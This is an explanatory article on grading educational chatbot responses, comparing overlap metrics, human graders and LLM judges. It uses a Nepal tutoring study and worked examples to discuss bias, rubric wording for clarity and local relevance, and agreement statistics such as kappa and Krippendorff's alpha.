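# Grading Educational Chatbot Responses: Human Graders, LLM Judges and the Biases of Each

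## What is graded, and by whom

An educational chatbot answers students' questions or tutors them in dialogue using a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text after training on large amounts of it. Developers, schools and ministries grade samples of its responses to decide whether to release, buy or change it. Evaluators grade correctness, but also qualities that have more to do with teaching than with knowing the subject, such as clarity (how well a student at the intended grade level could follow the response) and contextual relevance (how well the response fits its setting). The setting may be the syllabus, the place where the student lives or the dialogue so far, and a relevance grade is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which. The grader is either a person or another LLM.

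Suppose a Grade 5 student in Nepal asks how much interest her mother will pay on a loan of 50,000 rupees, at 10 percent simple interest a year, over two years. One chatbot gives a plain response:

> Your mother pays 10 rupees a year for every 100 rupees she borrows. There are 500 hundreds in 50,000, so she pays 5,000 rupees a year, or 10,000 rupees over two years.

Another gives a dense one:

> Simple interest grows linearly on the principal, so I = Prt. With P = 50,000, r = 0.10 and t = 2, I = 10,000. Interest is proportional to principal, so a $500 car loan on the same terms would accrue $100.

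Both responses are correct in every step, so a grader who checks only the arithmetic has to give them the same mark. A ten-year-old can follow the plain response. The dense response assumes algebra she has probably not met, and its one illustration is in a currency she does not use. It fails on clarity and local relevance, but it is relevant to the dialogue because it answers her question. If the plain response miscounted the hundreds, it would be wrong but still clear and locally relevant. Real models can also be more accurate than clear. In *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested models for Nepal's schools, using problems that included a loan problem of this kind. Kimi K2 got 95 percent of solutions right but passed for clarity only 78 percent of the time.

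### Why matching against a reference answer fails

The cheapest grader is a program that compares the response with a reference answer written in advance. Exact-match scoring passes a response only if it is identical to the reference, so it suits questions with a single permissible answer. *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) uses it only for the closed questions, such as multiple choice, in its collection of Greek entrance exams. Both responses to the loan problem pass if the program compares only the final number, but both fail if it compares the whole text, unless one of them repeats the reference word for word.

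Word-overlap metrics give partial credit for shared wording. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002) to evaluate machine translation. For each n from 1 to 4, the program lists the n-word sequences in the response and computes p<sub>n</sub>, the share of them that also occur in the reference. (A sequence that the reference contains once can earn credit only once.) The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP that falls below 1 when the response is shorter than the reference:

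BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the teacher's reference is "The interest for two years is 10,000 rupees". The last sentence of the plain response, "She pays that twice, which makes 10,000 rupees", shares two of its eight words with the reference, one of its seven word pairs and no longer sequence, so its BLEU score is 0. The wrong answer "The interest for two years is 12,000 rupees" shares 7/8 of its words, 5/7 of its word pairs, 4/6 of its three-word sequences and 3/5 of its four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 1/4, and the score is its fourth root, 0.71. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of metrics, also called ROUGE, for grading summaries by how much of the reference they recover. ROUGE also ranks the wrong answer higher, because it recovers seven of the reference's eight words, while the right one recovers two.

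Papineni and colleagues expected BLEU to match human judgment only on average over a whole collection of texts, and they warned that scores for single sentences would often differ from it. But averaging helps only if chance differences in wording cancel out, and a chatbot that habitually explains things in its own words loses marks every time. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) examined 284 correlations from 34 papers and concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU to diagnose translation systems, but not using it outside translation or to grade individual texts.

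Work on educational chatbots mostly supports him. In *AlgoRAG*, Adhikari (2026) tested a chatbot for algorithm courses on 179 exam-style questions, and every response got a BLEU score of zero. BLEU measures how many word sequences, up to four words long, a response shares with a reference answer. One can prove that a function grows no faster than linearly by finding explicit constants, taking a limit or bounding each term, and these proofs share almost no four-word sequences. The zeros are therefore not evidence that the responses taught badly. The same responses averaged 0.76 out of 1 on six yes-or-no criteria. This is weak evidence that they taught well, because several criteria concern form, such as enumerated steps and typeset formulas, and Adhikari does not say who applied them.

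*SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Two annotators scored 120 pairs of comments on student writing on how close the two comments came to making the same point, and the researchers then looked for an automatic method that would reproduce the scores. BLEU and a similar metric had correlations below 0.1 with the annotators' scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, reached 0.67 at best. A language model given the annotators' written guideline reached 0.81.

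Embeddings can also mislead. BERTScore uses them to match words by meaning instead of spelling. In Kyriazi and colleagues' test, it gave 0.70 to a completely wrong mathematics answer, while a language model acting as judge gave the same answer 0. Average BERTScores for the four models tested ranged from 64 to 71 percent, while the judge's averages ranged from 31 to 84 percent. The judge also made errors, occasionally awarding a quarter of the marks for effort on a wrong answer. Tutoring dialogue is harder to score because several quite different replies may all be good. *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* (2023) reports that BLEU and BERTScore both correlated poorly with human judgments of tutors' replies, and *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) notes that a reply as empty as "Hello" can inflate such scores.

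Other evidence is more favorable to overlap metrics. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, BLEU correlated at 0.70 and ROUGE at 0.68 with the grades that human reviewers gave to 45 solutions. Some agreement is to be expected, because the reviewers graded against the same reference solution that the metrics used. Overlap metrics can apparently help check whether a response contains certain expected content.

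Clarity and contextual relevance depend on how well a response suits the student, but comparing the response with a reference answer does not take the student into account. If the teacher had written the reference in terms of Prt, the dense response would have scored higher, and a better measure of similarity would only have made that result more consistent. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) objects more generally that these metrics were not designed to measure teaching. According to *TutorCaseBench* (2026), evaluators of AI tutors have since moved to criteria drawn from pedagogy but have not agreed on which ones to use.

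### Human graders and LLM judges

Applying such criteria requires a grader that can interpret a response. A human grader receives the student's question, any earlier dialogue, the response, and a rubric with the criteria, the scale and some examples. The grader returns a score for each criterion, perhaps with a comment. For the loan problem, the rubric might require that a response use no terms Grade 5 students have yet to learn in order to pass for clarity. The rubric does not list those terms, but a grader familiar with the curriculum would know them.

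An LLM judge receives much the same material, supplied as text in a prompt. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists its inputs as the type of comparison, the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge can return a result (a score, a ranking or a label), an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The prompt can also describe the student. In *EduAdapt* (2025), the judge gets the student's grade level along with a model answer. Anything the prompt omits has to come from the judge's training. If the prompt lacks the syllabus, for example, the standard the judge applies to Grade 5 in Nepal depends on what its training text happened to contain.

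Human graders and LLM judges can work from nearly identical instructions. In *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, Abeysinghe and Circi (2024) had an expert, a novice and an LLM judge grade a chatbot that answers questions about American education reports. All three used five-point scales for correctness, clarity and three other qualities. The LLM judge was given an example for every point on the scale, while the people were given examples only for 1, 3 and 5. For clarity, the LLM judge's median grade was 5 on all five types of question, while the expert's medians ranged from 2 to 4. The judge was GPT-3.5, an old model that had also written the responses, so the result is more a warning against having a model grade its own responses than a measure of current judges.

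Other judges have a narrower job. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, built one that compares a new answer with an expert's and scores it from 0 to 5 for how many of the expert's core teaching points it covers. The expert decides which points matter, and the model only has to recognise them when they are worded differently. This avoids the problem with BLEU. It might not detect the problem with the dense response, which may cover every point an expert lists and still be too hard for the student to follow.

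Either kind of grader can work pointwise or pairwise. A pointwise grader scores one response alone, and might give the dense response 2 out of 5 for clarity. A pairwise grader chooses the better of two responses, here the plain one. Pairwise graders don't have to decide what a 2 means, but one response still wins when both are bad, and the choice alone doesn't show why the grader made it. Abeysinghe and Circi's raters preferred the chatbot's answers 47 percent of the time, but the developers couldn't tell from that figure what to repair. The separate scores were more useful. On questions that required only recall, the expert's median grade for correctness was 2 out of 5.

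### Bias, noise and validity

All graders make errors, which can be noise or bias. Noise varies from grade to grade, as when a teacher gives the plain response 4 for clarity on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, so it tends to cancel out over many grades. Bias does not cancel out, because it shifts many grades in the same direction. For example, a judge that favours formal prose will overrate the dense response and others like it.

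A grade can be written as q + b + e, where q is the quality, b the bias and e the noise. Averaging n independent grades shrinks the typical size of the noise by a factor of √n but does not change the bias. If the noise is typically one point and the bias is half a point, averaging a hundred grades reduces the noise to a tenth of a point and leaves the bias at half a point. A language model can produce a hundred grades cheaply, which helps somewhat with noise but does not reduce biases such as a preference for longer responses, which the 2023 MT-Bench study reported in an early trial of language models as judges.

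Some biases do little harm. A grader who scores every chatbot half a point too high still ranks them in the right order, but one who gives formal prose an extra half point may rank them wrongly.

Chehbouni and colleagues connect noise with reliability and bias with validity. Reliability is how consistently graders give the same response the same grade, and validity is whether a grade measures the quality it is named for. If three graders all give the dense response 5 for clarity because its formula is right and neatly set out, their grades are perfectly reliable but not valid, because they measure correctness or neatness rather than clarity.

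Steady grades are therefore not enough. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading is also steady. They tested seven LLM judges on texts edited in ways that should not affect a verdict, such as reordering clauses, and in ways that should change it. When the judges were set to a comparable level of steadiness, their verdicts stayed the same under about 95 percent of the harmless edits but changed under only 32 percent of the edits that mattered. The judges were deciding whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, so the figures may not apply to tutoring, but the method does. For example, a grader should give the plain response the same clarity grade after it is reworded without becoming harder, and a lower grade for local relevance after its rupees are changed to dollars.

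Most studies report a simpler measure, which is how far graders agree. Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance, and Krippendorff's alpha does the same for any number of graders, even if some grades are missing. On both, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Van Mullem and colleagues checked their judge on a calibration set, 100 responses that people had graded for this purpose. The judge gave the expert's exact score 55 percent of the time and came within one point 92 percent of the time. Its kappa was 0.66, in a version that counts near misses as partial agreement. Abeysinghe and Circi's human graders had an alpha of 0.52 for clarity and 0.12 for correctness. When people agree that little, a judge's agreement with any one of them is hard to interpret.

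An evaluator with ten thousand responses and two teachers cannot have the teachers read everything, and has no reason yet to trust an LLM judge's grades. The evaluator has to decide which grader to trust for which quality, and how to check. A calibration set can answer part of this, provided that the evaluator compares the judge's grades with the teachers' one quality at a time, because a judge that matches the teachers on the arithmetic in the dense response may still miss the problem with the dollars.

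## Writing criteria for clarity and contextual relevance

An evaluator needs to write down what counts as clear before comparing an LLM judge with teachers on clarity. Acharya and colleagues, who tested chatbots for Nepal's schools, wrote short criteria for both clarity and contextual relevance. Their study is a good example of how much the grading depends on the wording of the criteria.

### The Nepal study

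The questions came from Science and Mathematics textbooks for Grades 5 to 10 approved by Nepal's Curriculum Development Centre. Some required an explanation, such as how photosynthesis works in plants of the Terai, Nepal's southern plain. Others required a calculation, such as the interest on a loan, or several steps of reasoning. Four models answered them: GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Qwen3-235B (2025) and Kimi K2 (2025). People familiar with the curriculum marked the responses pass or fail on seven metrics: following the prompt, factual correctness, clarity, contextual relevance, engagement, avoidance of harmful content, and accuracy of the solution.

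A response passes on clarity if its language is "appropriate for the target grade (5–10), jargon-free, and logically structured." It passes on contextual relevance if it uses "examples/analogies relatable to the Nepalese context", such as local geography, plants or culture, and fails if its examples are generic or Western.

| Model | Clarity | Contextual relevance | Solution accuracy | Mean of all seven metrics |
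|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.909 | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.976 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.906 | 0.950 | 0.996 | 0.974 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.901 | 0.903 | 0.975 | 0.953 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.775 | 0.801 | 0.951 | 0.908 |

Clarity was the lowest of the seven scores for every model. The worst result the study highlights is Kimi K2's relevance on Grade 5 mathematics, where 61.29 percent of responses passed. Acharya and colleagues do not say how many questions they used, but the smallest sample that gives this percentage is 31 responses with 19 passes. If that was the sample, the true pass rate could plausibly lie between about 44 and 76 percent.

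They also conclude that models often do worse on material for younger students. This is true for mathematics, where the average over all models and metrics was 0.899 in Grade 5 and 0.965 in Grade 9, but not for science, where the lowest average was in Grade 7. Because these averages combine all seven metrics, we can't tell from them whether the Grade 5 explanations were harder to follow or just used examples that were less local.

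The means in the last column have the same problem. Each metric counts for one seventh, so a chatbot whose responses no student could follow would still average 0.857 if it were perfect on the other six metrics. Every model scored 1.000 on avoiding harmful content, which raised all the means without helping to distinguish the models. More than a fifth of Kimi K2's responses failed for clarity, but its mean was still 0.908.

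A school would probably rather know what percentage of responses passed every metric. The published figures give only a range for this, assuming that the graders applied every metric to every response. For Kimi K2, the range is 36 to 78 percent. The upper limit is its pass rate for clarity, and the lower limit assumes that no response failed more than one metric. For GPT-4o, the range is 83 to 91 percent.

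Acharya and colleagues say that using human graders avoided the biases of LLM judges. No LLM graded the responses, but the human grades may not have been any less biased. Acharya and colleagues do not report how many people graded, how often the graders agreed or whether they knew which model had written a response. A grader who expected little of Kimi K2 could have marked it down without anyone noticing. The study also did not have an LLM judge grade the same responses, so it could not measure the bias that the human graders supposedly avoided.

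The paper also says that pass-or-fail marks ensure high agreement between graders. It gives no figure, but the work it borrows its method from offers some support. In programming, a unit test checks one small piece of a program. Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUnit*, extend this to text with natural-language unit tests, which are questions about a response that a grader can answer separately. In their experiment, 15 annotators chose the better of two responses to each of 20 queries. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.04 among annotators who simply chose, which is hardly above chance. It was 0.32 among those who first rated both responses against a five-point specification, and 0.52 among those who first answered a set of unit tests.

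That is encouraging for checks in general, though the study was small. It supports the Nepal rubric less strongly, because experienced annotators in the experiment had written four to eight tests for each query, whereas six of the seven Nepal metrics closely follow general questions that Saad-Falcon and colleagues use for all kinds of chatbots. Only contextual relevance is new. The wording of the other metrics is similar to that of the general questions, with "articulated in a clear and understandable manner" in one list and "articulated clearly" in the other.

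Specific tests are not necessarily better than general ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' scoring model picked the response people preferred 82 percent of the time when a language model wrote the tests for each query, and 91 percent of the time with eight general tests. Asking only whether the response was helpful worked about as well as using those eight tests with equal weights. Fitting the weights to human preferences raised the figure to 93 percent, which is another reason to doubt a plain average of seven metrics.

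### Relevant to what?

Of the three settings that contextual relevance can refer to (syllabus, locality and dialogue), the Nepal criterion covers only locality.

A response fits the syllabus if it relies on what students at that grade have learned and uses the methods their course teaches. The dense response to the loan problem does not fit because of its algebra, and changing its dollars to rupees would not fix that. The Nepal rubric covers the syllabus under other criteria, which require facts to agree with the curriculum or with scientific consensus and language to suit the grade. None of its metrics covers whether the method is the one in the textbook. With rupees in place of dollars, the dense response could pass on correctness, accuracy and contextual relevance, and lose marks only for clarity.

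Relevance can also mean fit to the dialogue. In *PIVOT*, a method for steering chatbots toward particular teaching moves, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count a response as relevant if it is consistent with the conversation and bears on it, a criterion they take from *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*. Two annotators labelled 160 responses for relevance, fluency and type of teaching move, with an overall kappa above 0.88. Agreement this high is unusual for teaching qualities, perhaps partly because graders need only the transcript, whereas they need a textbook to grade fit to the syllabus and some knowledge of the place to grade fit to a locality.

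The grader has to see the relevant part of the transcript. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) describes a tutoring rubric with a criterion for the learner's growth, which the judge could not score because it was never given the student's next message.

A relevance score from PIVOT therefore measures something largely different from one from the Nepal study, because the dense response would pass PIVOT's criterion and fail the Nepal study's.

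Another problem is that the locality criterion can fail good responses that don't need a local example. If a student asks why 7 is a prime number, a good response might mention no place, plant, food or currency. Read literally, the Nepal rubric would fail this response, because its guiding question, "Is the example contextually relevant?", presupposes an example and its pass condition requires one. That result is hard to defend, since the student has lost nothing. A developer who tuned a chatbot to pass would end up with local references in every proof, which would make the responses longer and perhaps harder to follow.

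Passing all such responses is not much better. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 60 need no example and have none, and 40 contain an example, which in 10 cases is foreign. The score then depends on the rule for the 60:

- If they fail, the chatbot scores 30 percent.
- If they pass, it scores 90 percent.
- If the grader leaves them out, it scores 30 out of 40, or 75 percent.

Acharya and colleagues do not say which rule their graders followed, so GPT-4o's score of 0.978 may mean that it chooses examples well or that many of its responses needed none.

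Leaving out responses that contain no examples seems the best rule, provided that the evaluator also reports how many remain. Under this rule, however, a chatbot that never gives examples would never be graded on the criterion. To prevent this, the evaluator can decide which questions call for an example before anyone sees the responses. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models design English lessons, does something similar with weights. Suitability for the learners' age counts for 10 points when a task concerns primary-school children and for 2 when it concerns adults. A weight of zero would remove a criterion from the tasks it does not fit.

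The wording of some Nepal questions largely determines whether a response is contextually relevant. The photosynthesis question asks about plants in the Terai, so a response that ignores them has not followed the prompt. It may also fail on contextual relevance, and would then be marked down twice for the same fault. The loan problem is already in rupees, so a response to it is unlikely to fail on contextual relevance.

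Where an example is needed, one should be enough. *TutorCaseBench*, which tests how AI tutors support students with challenging behaviour, has criteria that describe alternative approaches to the same difficulty. A response succeeds if it meets any one of them, because requiring several could favour broad, abstract responses over those that apply a single approach well. A rubric that lists geography, plants and culture needs the same rule, or graders may reward a response for squeezing in all three.

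### What makes a response clear

Acharya and colleagues describe three faults in the models' explanations: university-level vocabulary for Grade 5 concepts, skipped logical steps, and dense, unstructured blocks of information. A developer might fix the vocabulary with a word list, the missing steps with an instruction to show all working, and the dense blocks with shorter sentences. But the graders gave only one mark for clarity, so a developer who knows that 22 percent of Kimi K2's responses failed can't tell which fix to make.

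Dense blocks of text are a problem largely because the student has to hold too much in mind at once. Working memory is limited, and a novice has less prior knowledge to help group the pieces. Keeping this load low can conflict with other parts of clarity, because explaining every new word and showing every step makes a response longer. Support that helps a beginner can also get in the way of a more advanced student. A fully worked response that is right for Grade 5 may be tedious in Grade 10, so a clarity criterion has to specify the intended reader.

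The rubric in *SafeTutors* (2026) grades clarity from 0 to 5 on structure alone, and a one-sentence response can score at most 1. That limit would apply to "She pays 5,000 rupees a year, so she pays 10,000 rupees over two years", although many ten-year-olds could follow it. The dense response might well get a 4 for its three orderly sentences. Graders could probably apply this scale consistently, because they can see sentences, headings and numbered steps. But the scale measures organisation, and to some extent length, more than whether the student would understand.

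Graders who score presentation and correctness separately may still give them similar grades. For *Language Models as Science Tutors* (Chevalier, Geng et al., 2024), 17 researchers with teaching experience wrote questions about textbook chapters and graded four models' answers on both. For three of the models, the two average grades were within about two points of each other on a 100-point scale. GPT-4, for example, got 92.3 for presentation and 91.9 for correctness. More accurate models may also write better, or graders who liked an answer may have raised both grades. The definition of presentation also covers clarity of explanation and general form but doesn't specify a reader. In the Nepal study, where the criterion specified a grade level, clarity was 7 to 18 points below solution accuracy. The studies differ in too many ways for this to prove anything, but specifying the reader gives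 graders a reason to mark down a correct answer.

### Checks, scales and choices

A grader can apply a criterion as a pass-or-fail check, as a scale with a description (an anchor) for each point, or as a choice between two responses.

Edgell and colleagues chose pass-or-fail checks because the difference between neighbouring points on a scale is often too subtle to teach to people or to an LLM judge. Checks alone did not make their graders reliable. Language-teaching practitioners who applied the criteria gave the same verdict 89.8 percent of the time, but their alpha was only 0.362. This can happen when nearly all verdicts are passes, because two graders who pass almost everything will usually agree whether or not they notice the same faults. The Nepal pass rates are mostly above 0.9, so high agreement there would also have been weak evidence of reliability.

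Pass/fail checks also don't show how far a response falls short. A response with one hard word gets the same fail as one that is unreadable throughout. The evaluator also has to decide whether borderline responses pass, and that decision can affect the results. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) ranked LLM judges by how well they assessed AI agents' use of software tools, with verdicts of 0, 0.5 or 1. Removing the middle verdict produced a ranking that had almost no correlation with the original (0.03). However, the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, which rewarded judges that hedged, so a different conversion might have changed the ranking less.

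A rating scale records degrees of quality, but graders may not be able to use all its points. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales on several general benchmarks and found that people and LLM judges agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an earlier test, ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores showed that its grades separated only three levels of quality: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. A clarity score of 9 from such a judge would not indicate a clearer response than a 7. Newer judges may make finer distinctions, but an evaluator should check this before reporting a difference of one point.

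A grader who chooses between two responses has to combine every quality they care about into one judgment. If one response is easier to follow and the other has a better local example, the choice depends on how that grader weighs the two, which may be why Saad-Falcon and colleagues' annotators agreed so little when they had no criteria. An evaluator can ask for a separate choice on each quality, but the number of choices grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing every pair of m models on one question takes m(m − 1)/2 choices, while grading each model separately takes m grades. Four models need 6 choices or 4 grades, and nine models need 36 choices or 9 grades. Chevalier and colleagues had GPT-4 do both and found that its choices produced the same rankings as its grades, and that the grades cost much less.

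For a school deciding whether to use a chatbot, several pass-or-fail checks are usually best, because a failed check shows what to fix. A middle mark is worth adding if the rubric clearly defines it. Pairwise comparison is more useful to a developer who has two versions of a chatbot and only needs to know which is better.

### Rewriting a vague criterion

*iRULER* (2026) includes a rubric for judging other rubrics. Its highest level requires language that describes "precise, specific, observable evidence", and its lowest is for language that is mainly subjective. By that standard, the Nepal clarity condition is in the middle. It names a range of grades, but "appropriate", "jargon-free" and "logically structured" leave much to the grader. For the Grade 5 loan problem, an evaluator could replace it with three checks:

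| Check | Pass | Fail | Borderline, with ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary:** the class has met every term and symbol, or the response explains it on first use. | "Your mother pays 10 rupees a year for every 100 rupees she borrows." | "Simple interest grows linearly on the principal." | "The principal, which is the amount she borrowed, is 50,000 rupees." Pass: the word is new, but the explanation comes at once. |
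| **Order of steps:** the response shows each calculation the student needs, in an order she could follow. | "There are 500 hundreds in 50,000, so she pays 500 × 10 = 5,000 rupees a year." | "With P = 50,000, r = 0.10 and t = 2, I = 10,000." | "Ten percent of 50,000 is 5,000." Pass only if the class has already learned to find ten percent of a number. |
| **Load:** no sentence introduces more than three new numbers or symbols. | "She pays 5,000 rupees a year." | "So I = Prt." | "There are 500 hundreds in 50,000, so she pays 5,000 rupees a year, or 10,000 rupees over two years." Pass: it introduces exactly three. |

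The borderline examples are the most useful part, since graders seldom disagree about the obvious cases. A response has to pass all three checks to count as clear, but the evaluator should also report each check separately. A grader who has never taught in Nepal can apply the vocabulary check with a list of the terms the class has seen, and so can an LLM judge.

The limit of three new numbers is arbitrary, and a stricter limit would fail the last sentence of the plain response. A response could also pass all three checks and still confuse the student, for instance with a misleading analogy. To catch this, the rubric could add an overall question, such as whether a Grade 5 student could redo the calculation with a different loan after reading the response. If teachers often answer no for responses that pass all three checks, the rubric is missing something.

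Local relevance needs a similar check, which could be whether a Grade 5 student in the district would recognise every currency, place, plant, food or festival that the response introduces. The district matters because what is familiar to students varies within a country. Acharya and colleagues mention snow in tropical contexts as an example irrelevant to a Nepalese student, but a child in the high Himalaya knows snow well.

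Asking people whether they approve of a rubric is a poor way to test it. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 39 postgraduate students rated whether the criteria for each task could distinguish good responses from poor ones. The ratings averaged 3.93 out of 5, but the students agreed no more than chance would predict on which criteria were adequate (alpha = −0.01). Few of them had taught, which may partly explain the lack of agreement. A better test is to have two people grade the same responses and then discuss every disagreement, as the annotators for PIVOT did when they refined their rubrics.

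### When the criterion matters more than the grader

Writing criteria carefully is worthwhile because changing the criterion can change a score more than changing the grader. In *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026), five small language models tutored a simulated student, another language model instructed to hold a particular mathematical misconception. After five turns of tutoring, the student attempted a new problem. The researchers scored the same 2,250 dialogues in several ways. When success required the student's answer to match the reference exactly, the tutors succeeded in 42.1 percent of dialogues. The rate was 45.8 percent when a program extracted the number and allowed a small tolerance, and 81.3 percent when an LLM judge also accepted paraphrases and evidence of sound reasoning.

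Replacing the judge made much less difference. The first judge came from OpenAI, and judges from Anthropic and Google gave 75.4 and 78.2 percent. The three judges' verdicts had a kappa of 0.85. The choice of tutor mattered about as little, with success rates from 77.8 to 84.4 percent under the first judge. Three people also graded 200 of the dialogues, in two sets of 100. The judges' kappa with the majority human verdict ranged from 0.74 to 0.91. The people's average kappa with one another was only 0.51 and 0.55 on the two sets, though a majority verdict is easier to match than a single person's because it is steadier.

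In 949 dialogues, the student failed exact match but passed the judge. In 222 of these, the number was right but written in a different form, so exact match was wrong. In the other 727, the numerical program also failed the student, and the judge gave credit for a paraphrase or for reasoning. Whether all 727 are successes depends on what the score is for. Lee and colleagues define success as solving the new problem, which a student who reasons well but gives the wrong number has not done, even if the misconception is gone. The human grades can't be used to decide this, because the human graders rated understanding, which the judge also credited.

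The criterion also affected which misconceptions seemed easiest to correct. Under the LLM judge, tutors corrected 89.9 percent of conceptual misconceptions, 80.9 percent of procedural ones and 73.2 percent of factual ones. Under exact match, these differences nearly disappeared. A developer who saw only the judge's scores might start by improving how the tutor handles factual misconceptions, a choice the exact-match scores would not support.

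The comparison changes both the criterion and the grader, because a program scores exact match. Lee and colleagues also present exact match as a deliberately harsh test, not as a standard for tutoring. A better test would have had one judge apply both the strict criterion and the generous one. Even so, judges with the same criterion differed by only six points, so the change of grader is unlikely to explain most of the 39-point gap. Acharya and colleagues could test the effect of the criterion alone with the responses they already have, by asking the same graders to mark them again with "not applicable" as an option for local relevance.

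## Measuring agreement between graders

After two people grade the same responses on a criterion, an evaluator can measure how closely they agree, then check whether an LLM judge agrees with them as closely as they agree with each other. The choice of measure matters because the same set of grades can score 0.90 on one measure and 0.39 on another.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose two teachers mark 200 responses pass or fail for clarity:

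| | Teacher B passes | Teacher B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher A passes** | 172 | 10 | 182 |
| **Teacher A fails** | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| **Total** | 182 | 18 | 200 |

Percent agreement is the share of responses that get the same grade from both teachers:

p<sub>o</sub> = (172 + 8) / 200 = 0.90

This is easy to explain to a school, but some of the agreement is luck. Each teacher passes 91 percent of the responses. If they handed out their passes without reading anything, they would both pass 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.8 percent of responses and both fail 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8 percent, so they would agree on 83.6 percent. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement, p<sub>e</sub>, and divides by the most the teachers could have gained over it:

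κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>) = (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39

If the teachers had instead passed 90 responses together, failed 90 together and disagreed on the same 20, they would still have agreed on 90 percent, but chance agreement would have been only 0.50 and kappa would have been 0.80. When nearly all grades are the same, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply, which is known as the prevalence problem.

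Some evaluators conclude that kappa understates agreement and use Gwet's AC1 instead. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average pass rate of the two graders. For the table, chance agreement is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.16, and AC1 is 0.88.

But an LLM judge that passes every response would agree with Teacher A on 182 of the 200, or 91 percent, which is higher than Teacher B's agreement. Its AC1 would be 0.90, also higher than Teacher B's. Its kappa would be 0, because chance agreement is also 0.91. An evaluator who relied on percent agreement or AC1 would prefer this judge to a second teacher, even though the judge would never find an unclear response.

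Cases like this are normal for clarity grades, since most responses pass, as they did in Nepal.

The simplest safeguard is to report the whole table. Of the 18 responses that Teacher A failed, Teacher B failed only 8, so the teachers agree well about clear responses but poorly about unclear ones. Neither 0.39 nor 0.88 shows this alone, but kappa is more useful to an evaluator looking for unclear responses.

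In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) had language models answer Grade 9 questions from Japan's national school assessment, and two of the researchers marked the open answers. They agreed on 70 percent of GPT-5's ten open mathematics answers, with a kappa of 0.00. Their average pass rate was 85 percent. These three figures are only possible if one rater passed all ten answers and the other passed seven.

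Takami and colleagues attribute the kappa of 0 for GPT-5 to prevalence, but that is only part of the explanation. The same raters passed 90 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's mathematics answers and had a kappa of 1.00, because they both failed the same answer. They never agreed on a fail for GPT-5. Ten answers are also too few for a stable figure. If the lenient rater had failed one of the three disputed answers, kappa would have risen from 0 to 0.41.

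### Scales and larger groups of graders

On a five-point scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each pair of grades a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is usually the distance (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights). Weighted kappa suits two graders who use an ordered scale.

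Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but it estimates chance agreement by pooling everyone's grades instead of keeping each grader's separate. Its penalty for disagreement can be adapted to pass-or-fail marks, ordered scales or numerical scores. Alpha allows for missing grades, so it is the natural choice when several teachers each grade only some of the responses. The prevalence problem also affects alpha, which is also 0.39 for the table above.

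For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between responses rather than from differences between graders or noise. One version measures consistency and ignores a grader's uniform leniency, while another measures absolute agreement and counts that leniency as error. Evaluators can also calculate the ICC for one grader or for the average of several. An ICC of 0.50 for a single teacher becomes 0.75 for the average of three, so a report that doesn't say which version it used can make graders look much more reliable than they are.

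### Correlation and agreement

Correlation measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together. It does not measure whether the scores are the same. Suppose a lenient grader always gives one point more than a strict one:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict grader** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Lenient grader** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The correlation and the ICC for consistency are both 1.00. The graders never give the same score, so percent agreement is 0 and unweighted kappa is −0.25, which is worse than chance. Kappa is 0.29 with linear weights and 0.68 with quadratic weights, and the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.72. If the pass mark is 3, the strict grader passes two responses and the lenient one passes four.

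Takami and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the eleven models' open answers to the Japanese science questions. Its scores for the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human raters' scores but were on average 10 percentage points lower. With a pass mark of 60 percent, six models would have passed under the human raters and three under GPT-4o. The correlation was weaker in mathematics (0.60) and close to zero in Japanese language, which had only four open questions.

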